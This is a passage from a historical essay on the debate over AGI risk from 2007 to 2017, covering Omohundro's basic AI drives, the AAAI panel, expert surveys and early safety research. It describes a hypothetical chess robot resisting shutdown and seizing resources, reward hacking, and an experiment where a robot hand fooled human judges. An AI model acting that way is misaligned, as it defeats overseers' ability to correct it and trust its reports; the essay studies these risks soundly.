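These two parts of the plan are hard to combine. Deep Blue's programmers had written its aim in code that people could read. If a machine learns its values from examples, as Samuel's checkers program learned its weights, people who inspect it may find thousands of numbers and no recognisable aim. The computer will still execute its code exactly, but that helps only if somebody can identify the code's aim.

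Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted, "We don't know how to build an AI with human-level intelligence". They argued only that nobody could rule out its arrival within a few decades and that the stakes justified preparing. A reader could accept this modest claim while doubting nearly everything they wrote about how such a machine would behave.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the most influential argument about how AGI would behave. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) rejects the natural assumption that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". He presented the argument in Memphis in March 2008, after the first conference on AGI. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave "like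 a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being switched off, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

His reasoning begins with a result from economics. An agent's utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

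EU(a) = P(o<sub>1</sub> | a) × U(o<sub>1</sub>) + P(o<sub>2</sub> | a) × U(o<sub>2</sub>) + …

An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Economists have proved that an agent whose choices cannot be described this way can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Omohundro's example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city, a travel agent can collect three dollars for a round trip.

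Competitors and natural selection remove such weaknesses only when somebody is exploiting them. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for all of them in advance and fix any that did not take too many resources. He therefore expected "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" to come close to being an expected-utility maximiser, whether its builders had used neural networks, logic or anything else.

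The unpleasant behaviour then follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the robot values each win at 1 and expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on. If it does nothing when its owner reaches for the switch, it gets 0. If it tries to block the switch, with a 10% chance of success, it can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it tries. It does this even though nobody gave it a fear of death and its utility function does not mention the switch. The same kind of calculation favours acquiring more computers, because they would help it win, and protecting its utility function, because a future self that preferred draughts would win fewer games of chess.

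Omohundro did not think locking the machine out of its own code would work, because it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If its designers gave it a strong aversion to changing itself, it might build another machine to do the work. He was more hopeful about choosing the goal carefully. A robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible can increase the number without playing. If its goal refers to actual games, he argued, it has no reason to do this.

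Burden describes later work by Nate Soares and colleagues that found problems with trying to fix this by rewarding the robot for being switched off. If being switched off is worth less than 1,000, the robot still resists. If it is worth more, the robot tries to make its owner press the switch. If it is worth exactly 1,000, the robot becomes reckless, because it can get itself switched off whenever a gamble fails. An even chance of 2,000 wins or none would otherwise be worth 1,000 on average, but it is now worth 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,500.

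Omohundro's argument is weakest where it moves from consistency to these particular drives. The economists' theorem describes how a consistent agent chooses, but doesn't specify what it wants. A machine could consistently prefer to be off whenever its owner wants it off, or care only about the current game, and nobody could exploit it for that. The drives appear when a goal extends far into the future and leaves out people's wish to stay in control. Many goals that a careless designer might choose are like this, so the warning is a good one, but "almost every" is too strong. Burden also points out that people are the most general intelligence we know, and they do not obviously maximise anything.

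### The word comes back

Omohundro's audience was part of a small movement. By 2006 most AI researchers worked on specific problems and treated general intelligence as a distant ideal, if they thought about it at all. Müller and Bostrom describe a small minority who believed it was time to pursue general intelligence directly, typically under the label "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used that label as the title of a 2007 book, and Goertzel helped edit the proceedings of the Memphis conference.

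The people who feared AGI and the people who wanted to build it often attended the same events. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner who was founding the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual summit in San Francisco. When he said he would discuss different approaches to building AGI, he hesitated before the word "AGI". Using it in front of an ordinary scientific audience would still have risked his reputation, but this audience had come to hear about AGI.

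### Two arguments that it can be done

The philosopher David Chalmers, who had earlier answered Penrose, gave the planners' assumption a more careful defence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and asked what would have to be true for it to happen. Its starting point is human-level AI, and he offered two arguments that people will build it. One starts from the brain:

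1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means copying its working parts in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean things that might stop people, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. He was claiming much more than the brain's existence proves, because he said that people would be able to copy the brain, and to do so on a computer.

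According to *Emulation argument for human-level AI*, the most debated assumption is that an emulation would be conscious, or that intelligence does not need consciousness. The objection that a copy might not be conscious is weak when "AI" refers to ability. If consciousness affects what people do, it must do so by affecting the brain, and a copy that left out those effects would not behave like the original and so would not be an emulation. If consciousness has no effect on what people do, the copy does not need it. The objection would be stronger if the effects of consciousness depended on something no computer can reproduce, as Penrose believed, but it would then be an objection to the second premise.

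The other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by a mechanical process with no miracles in it.
2. If evolution could produce it, then we can produce it before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution had no plan and no understanding of what it was producing, while engineers have both. But evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to work with, and it may have been lucky. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone discussing the question would be living on such a planet. Our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but gives little idea of how hard that is. This objection weakens the claim that AGI will arrive "before long", but not the claim that it is possible.

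Chalmers did not think that emulation alone would lead to an intelligence explosion. According to *The New Atlantis* (2009), he told the 2008 summit that an explosion needs an "extendible method", a way of making intelligence that people or machines can keep improving to produce greater intelligence. A copied brain could be run faster, but somebody would need to understand how it works to make it more intelligent. His article drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*, so at least some academics were now willing to discuss the subject in print.

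People could accept that AGI was possible without worrying about it. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed machines far more intelligent than humans, and he saw no reason in principle why they would never arrive. But he thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate than a few decades.

### The AAAI panel

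As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later because so many people were becoming concerned about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.

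AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They were some of the best-known people in the field. Sebastian Thrun had led the team behind a car that drove itself across the desert, and Andrew Ng would soon help revive interest in neural networks. Oren Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on stopping software agents from doing harm, and David Waltz had made one of the very few published forecasts of human-level AI in the 1980s. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to concerns that people could lose control of them.

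The panel divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe's group was to study potentially disruptive advances, although the panel's report describes the group's subject as shorter-term challenges. Waltz's group studied ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering.

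*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, presented the findings that August. McAllester's group had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about it, a coming "singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to teach the public about AI's benefits and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

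The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do would be valuable, because it could reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a study of the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman wrote that such work would probably improve understanding of how likely such an explosion was and what risks it carried.

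These recommendations are in tension. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for telling the public that it was unlikely. Horvitz and Selman mention the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable but never state them. They come closest when they contrast their meeting with the one in 1975. The biologists had faced sudden advances and halted some of their experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers found "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

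Slow progress is a fair reason to expect more slow progress, but experts' past forecasts are a reason for caution. MIRI describes a survey of participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship about when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 correctly said 1997, 13 gave earlier dates, 28 gave later ones and one said never. These were specialists forecasting their own narrow field after two decades of steady improvement, and most were too pessimistic. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found that the experts contradicted each other. Knowing how to build AI systems evidently does not make someone good at predicting their progress, and that applies to Yudkowsky's side as well.

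The panel was also less united than its summary suggests. *The Singularity*, a blog post by Fortnow (2009), reports a conversation with McAllester, who had chaired the group that recommended reassurance. McAllester thought computers could outthink people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. He expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers, starting with automated help systems that were actually helpful. That prediction has held up very well. He expected an "AI chain reaction" to come later, in which a computer repeatedly improved itself.

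Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who was not on the panel, disagreed with McAllester entirely. "We are more than Turing machines," he wrote, and predicted that there would never be a singularity. He gave no argument beyond a personal belief that people have self-awareness and reasoning that no machine could match. One reader compared him to the 19th-century chemists who thought that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Fortnow was making the kind of impossibility claim that Lucas had tried to prove. The panel's scepticism was about likelihood, and it never claimed impossibility.

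Horvitz and Selman had promised a fuller document, but their 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still described the final report as not yet issued. In a reply published alongside the reprint, the AI researcher Itamar Arel wrote that the panel's findings reflected the field's disappointment at having had no great breakthrough, and that one might still come fairly soon. He warned that dismissing human-level AI could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had predicted the end of the human era, was relaxed. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought that more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

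### What the profession worked on

The panel drew up a good list of shorter-term problems. It wanted AI methods that protect people's privacy, and machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties and hand control smoothly back to a person. The panel asked who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people are affected when machines appear to care about them. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studies its victims for a long time before acting. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case but wanted researchers to prepare defences in advance. The New York Times reported that the scientists also wondered what a criminal could do with software that imitates a human voice. Such software has since become a common tool for fraud.

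Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the members, told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and thinking that the best-known prophets of superintelligence were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and governments were collecting on people's lives.

The panel was not responsible for everything that followed. Companies were already collecting data and selling products, which gave researchers their own reasons to work on privacy and liability. The panel's clearest result is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, traced the study to the panel and proposed 18 topics for it. One was loss of control, and he asked what research might help people understand and prevent it. But he also wrote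 that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and he expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised.

The study's first report, produced in 2016, left out general intelligence. Two members of the 2009 panel, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, had leading roles. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) explain that the report covered eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare and policing, because specialised systems were already affecting them. They write that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction" and argue that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so it is a mistake to assume that a machine that can do one will soon do the other. This was true of the systems they had studied but a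 poor guide to the future, since general-purpose language models were only a few years away.

### Why the planners studied ideal agents

The people who expected AGI had none to examine, so they reasoned about a hypothetical one. An expected-utility maximiser was an obvious choice. Burden notes that AI research in general was moving towards models of rational agents at the time, so this was a standard tool. The model also let them draw conclusions without knowing how anybody would build AGI.

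Bostrom's best-known example of this method is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Limiting the goal to exactly one million paperclips might not make the machine safe. Suppose it scores 1 if it has made a million and 0 if it has not, so that its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. After counting the paperclips once it might be 99.9% sure, and after a second count 99.99% sure. Its score includes no penalty for counting, so it should count again, and then build better counting machines, without ever having a reason to stop.

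This is a real discovery about goals, made without a working system. But the conclusion depends on the machine being idealized. If the machine loses 0.001 for each count, it stops after the first, because the second gains it only 0.0009. A machine that only had to be "sure enough" would stop too. Bostrom's point still holds in a weaker form, since a designer has to think of such a limit and get it right. But the example doesn't show how often real designers would fail, which could only be learned from experience with real systems.

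This style of research owed more to the lack of suitable machines to study than to disbelief in the profession. Nobody in 2009 could have tested whether a machine with broad abilities would resist being switched off, because no such machine existed, and more researchers would not have changed that. Yudkowsky and colleagues also had little reason to study the programs of the day, because they thought that powerful AI would need new insights and might then improve very suddenly. They proposed to begin with idealised models, such as an imaginary program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement, and to make these gradually more realistic.

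Yet neither side took up all the problems that could already be studied. Samuel had found faults in a learning program's objective in 1959, and Weld and Etzioni had worked on harmful side effects in 1994. Researchers could have built a small version of Omohundro's robot and watched it learn to increase its win counter instead of playing chess. The panel's members were well qualified to run such experiments, and they and the planners agreed on verification. But the interim report set up no programme and named nobody to do the work, and most AI researchers had no reason to work on a problem that their leading colleagues had just called unlikely.

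So the main effect of disbelief was probably that fewer people worked on the problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues described their institute as "too small to carry out all the needed research", and hoped to interest outsiders. It was hard to recruit academics to a subject that Horvitz had compared to a religious belief. It can't have helped that the institute had begun outside the universities and published much of its early work itself.

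The two causes are hard to separate because the disbelief came largely from the lack of impressive systems. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Both conditions then changed within a few years of each other. Burden attributes the shift towards experiments after 2014 to the success of large neural networks, which gave researchers some idea of what advanced AI might look like. Burden also credits the attention around Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with helping to bring in people and money.

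## 2012 to 2019: experts argue over "never"

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a competition for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Within a few years deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, dominated AI research. About five years after co-chairing the 2009 AAAI panel, Selman wrote in slides for a talk that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, and that more of them saw human-level AI approaching.

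Selman's main reason was that machine perception was starting to work, "finally!", after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would identify what was in front of the machine. Even the car that crossed the desert in 2005 drove around "blind", he said. Once programs could see and hear, researchers could connect perception to all the older methods, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

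He added in an aside that AI researchers had not predicted this. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before anyone had enough computing power and data to make them work. This casts some doubt on the panel's reassurance in 2009, which relied heavily on the experts' own sense of how fast the field was moving.

Selman still doubted that machines had common sense. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Anyone can tell that the table was made of Styrofoam. Programs of the time could not reliably work this out, though language models now can.

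### What the surveys asked

Several groups surveyed experts between 2012 and 2017, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 replies. Of those who replied, the largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. They were asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited researchers.

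Respondents could also tick "never" at each level of probability. Two people ticked it for a 10% chance, seven for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Someone who never expects the chance to reach 90% may still think that such machines are more likely than not, so the 16.5% are not necessarily disbelievers. Only the two who ticked "never" at 10% came close to ruling such machines out. Yet nearly 18% of respondents had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in an earlier question, so some of them either contradicted themselves or misread a question.

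The strongest skeptics may not have answered the survey. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the experts who didn't reply expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to rule that out.

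Some who did take part had similar complaints, recorded in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Tom Ziemke wrote that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed such machines were possible. Mark Bishop cited Dreyfus and Searle and said he had to answer "never", because he could not imagine an algorithm with the understanding needed to combine the skills of many professions. But Benjamin Kuipers did not think Gödel's theorem was a barrier to AI, though he thought it showed how a barrier could appear from an unexpected direction, as one had for David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics.

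Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the AGI enthusiasts had made Müller and Bostrom's dates earlier. In early 2017 he asked other groups about the same kind of machine. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 AI conference authors, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news website. He offered "never" as an option but did not publish how many people chose it. Walsh wanted researchers to restrain public expectations, but his experts' median dates still fell within the lifetimes of many people already born.

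AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Katja Grace ran with four colleagues, received replies from 352 machine-learning researchers. It used a stricter definition, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Researchers asked when the chance of such machines would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely the machines were in 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

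Asking about jobs made a bigger difference. Researchers who first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, gave a median estimate of 90 years for a 50% chance that machines could do every job. But machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. As a group, the researchers predicted the harder achievement 50 years before the easier one, so any single date from a survey like this deserves little trust.

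Their forecasts for particular tasks were wrong in both directions. They gave machines a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 50 years, and a 10% chance within ten. Ten years later, AI systems were proving theorems of that standard. The researchers also thought a robot would probably be folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which did not happen.

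### One poll, two conclusions

By 2016 Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, was head of the Allen Institute for AI. He thought that Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives to people with a long record of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the wording. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered:

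| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The Fellows who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and those who said "never" together made up 92.5% of the total.

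The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, disputed this reading of the figures in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. The two suggested a headline that fitted the figures equally well: "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity.

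Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question could not support his headline, because a person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and be very worried about it. Etzioni had also combined people who thought superintelligence impossible with people who might have expected it in 2045. But the rival headline has a similar fault, since expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable, and "more than 25 years" has no upper limit. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one Fellow who wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Walsh also thought the question too ambiguous and its four answers too coarse to prove much.

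Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his view that claims about the risk should rest on data.

### What a one-in-four share for "never" implies

The poll can still help with a practical question, which is how much doubt about whether superintelligence will ever come should count against preparing for it. Suppose that an outsider has no reason to trust one Fellow more than another, and so treats their shares as probabilities. Suppose also that preparation takes 30 years, and that the 67.5% falls evenly between 25 and 100 years from now, which is 0.9% a year. If work starts at once, it ends in year 30. The chance that superintelligence arrives before then is

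7.5% + 5 × 0.9% = 12%

If people wait 25 years before starting, the work ends in year 55, and the chance is

7.5% + 30 × 0.9% = 34.5%

Waiting adds 22.5 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. It would have added 30 points if none of the Fellows had said "never" and the other answers had grown in proportion. So a 25% share for "never" reduces the benefit of starting early by a quarter. About 97% of the Fellows would have had to say "never" to reduce that benefit to one point.

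How far away AGI is matters much more. If the 67.5% is spread evenly between 25 and 1,000 years from now, waiting adds less than two points. "Not for centuries" was therefore a better argument for sceptics than "never", but Etzioni's poll could not show how many Fellows believed it. The calculation also assumes that early work is useful, which it would not be if nobody can make progress until more advanced machines exist.

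### The arguments against worrying

In the same month as Etzioni's article, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study published its first report, on AI and city life up to 2030. The report's *Overview* says that a race of superhuman robots like those in films is not on the horizon, "or probably even possible". Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among the report's 17 authors.

Russell (2019) wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that this was, to his knowledge, the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and Russell asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

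He read a little more into the sentence than it supports. It is about robots like those in films, includes the word "probably", and does not mention human-level AI. Brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that anything can exceed it. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the limit with an organ that has to fit through a birth canal and run on 20 watts. The report was about the next 15 years, so it did not need to say what was possible in principle. By doing so anyway, it gave the public an expert verdict without reasons.

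Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept" (Kelly, 2017). Kelly's reasons were that squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, calculators beat everybody at arithmetic, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence.

Russell had two answers. The first was that a machine might exceed people in every dimension that matters, and it would then be smarter however anyone weighted them. The second was that a machine might be dangerous even if it did not. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. The second answer is better because it shows that a creature can lose control of its future to another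 without any agreed measure of intelligence.

Kelly also argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialised one. This may be true, but AGI only has to match people, who face the same trade-offs, rather than the best specialised machine in every field. One computer can also run many specialised programs.

Kelly also observed, correctly, that the Church-Turing thesis ignores how long a calculation takes. He concluded that only something very like brain tissue could think like a person in real time. But a fast machine can imitate a slower one made of quite different parts without falling behind. Whether silicon can keep up with neurons depends on how much computation the brain does, which Kelly did not estimate.

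His best point was against "thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Curing cancer requires experiments, and living cells take days or years to respond however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine would transform medicine overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt Good's intelligence explosion, since many experiments on software need only computers. Kelly put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and supported work on friendly AI, but he thought the danger, like that of an asteroid strike, was too unlikely to govern policy.

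Andrew Ng, who had also been on the AAAI panel, made the best-known comparison. In an early 2015 interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which people might have to deal with hundreds of years from now. He added that translation programs had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. By March 2016 he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one. He was more concerned about jobs, and suggested paying people to study if they lost theirs.

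Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He also thought the comparison misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending huge sums on making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

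This answers the claim that a distant problem can wait, but not Ng's other point, that working on it now would be unproductive. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and could start designing something to deflect it, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like. To answer Ng fully, safety researchers had to find work they could do with existing systems.

Other sceptics accepted that such machines might be built but thought they would be harmless. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell gave Omohundro's answer, that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well do so,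 but it would have no reason to care about anything its designers had left out of those goals, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

### Was it tribalism?

Russell suspected that the denials came mainly from tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" when outsiders seem to be attacking AI. He found it odd to defend the field by saying it could never reach its own goal.

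There is some evidence for this. According to Selman, the AAAI panel had noticed that the warnings came from outside AI and thought them too alarmist. David Krueger, who was starting out in deep learning during these years, recalls that researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy, and that people around him wrote Russell off as a specialist in older, rule-based AI. Krueger is recalling this years later and has since campaigned on the risk, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account fits a remark by Russell in Alexander (2015), *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately saying the field should take the problem very seriously. One would expect this gap between public and private statements if researchers were closing ranks.

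However, Etzioni's poll was anonymous, so the 20 Fellows who answered "never" had no audience to impress. Tribalism does not explain Kelly either, since he was a journalist. Plenty of insiders did speak up. Alexander lists twelve, including Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on learning by trial and error, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg had predicted that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". His forecast was much better than the median of any survey.

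Fear of another AI winter is at least as good an explanation. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013, and Walsh gave the same warning at the end of his survey. Anybody who knew what happened after Lighthill's report had a practical reason to play down talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightening. Many researchers also had a technical reason for doubt, because they worked every day with programs that failed at things a child could do.

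Tribalism probably explains the tone of the dispute better than its content. The motives of people who say "never" do not show whether they are right. Russell knew this, since he had complained that Etzioni answered worries about AI by calling them a product of fear and ignorance.

Alexander thought the two sides hardly disagreed on what to do. Both the sceptics and the people who were worried said that a few bright people should look into the problem but nobody should panic. LeCun, for example, wrote that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautions. Grace's 2016 survey partly supports this. AI Impacts reports that two thirds of the researchers thought Russell's argument about badly specified objectives pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. But only a third thought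 the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI.

Krueger encountered this attitude at conferences. He recalls that by about 2016, people no longer mocked him when he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They told him it sounded interesting, then described their own research.

### Safety research that did not depend on AGI

Anyone who wanted such people to work on safety had to offer them problems that mattered whether or not AGI was coming. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did this. They worked at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, and wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results when people specify the wrong objective or make other mistakes in machine learning. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligent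 machines, which tended to make the discussion needlessly speculative, as critics had said. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and illustrated five of them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects).
- It gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera (reward hacking).
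- It has to decide which stray objects to throw away, and cannot ask its owner about every one (scalable oversight).
- It tries out new ways of mopping, and must not learn by experience what a wet mop does to an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Samuel and Etzioni had each worked on one of these problems decades earlier, but Amodei and colleagues described them in terms that machine-learning researchers used every day, and suggested experiments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that ordinary software engineering does not cover these problems because it depends on control rules that people write out explicitly. A machine-learning system acquires its rules during training and stores them in numbers that people cannot easily read.

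The side-effects problem shows why experiments were needed. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for cleaning a room and loses 0.1 for each second it takes. It would lose 0.5 points by taking five extra seconds to go round a vase, and it loses nothing for knocking the vase over, so it knocks it over. If the designer subtracts a point for every object the robot disturbs, it will go round the vase. But if it has to pick up 12 toys to clean the room, it will lose 12 points for moving them, so it does better by doing nothing. The designer needs a penalty that separates the changes people want from those they don't, and drawing that distinction is most of the original problem.

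This way of presenting safety worked, and Krueger credits the paper, together with the first workshop on AI safety at a major machine-learning conference, with making the subject more respectable. But "accident" suggests a mistake that somebody will notice and correct, and a cleaning robot is not clever enough to hide its mistakes or stop people from correcting them. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had worried most about systems that could do these things, and a researcher could work on all five problems without thinking about that danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticises the framework for a different reason. It compares three of the problems with real cases and argues that classifying accidents by where the technical design went wrong leaves out important parts of what happened.

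Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, gave another answer to doubts about AGI in an essay later in 2016. He considered what he called prosaic AGI, which people would build by extending known machine-learning methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Most sceptics thought this would not happen, and Yudkowsky and colleagues had also expected powerful AI to need new insights. Christiano claimed only that nobody could rule it out. If people did build AGI this way, it might arrive sooner than expected, leaving less time to prepare. It was also the only kind of AGI that researchers could already study, because they had early versions of its parts. He therefore proposed working out how to align existing methods in a way that would keep working as the systems became more capable.

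This was a much better reply to Ng than the asteroid argument, since it identified useful work that could start at once. It was also risky, because some of that work would be wasted if AGI needed quite different methods, although Christiano expected much of it to carry over.

In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested one such technique. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to earn high scores from that network. After about 900 comparisons it could do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. In another test, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned instead to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to the people judging it to be holding the ball.

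## The argument that minds cannot be modelled mathematically

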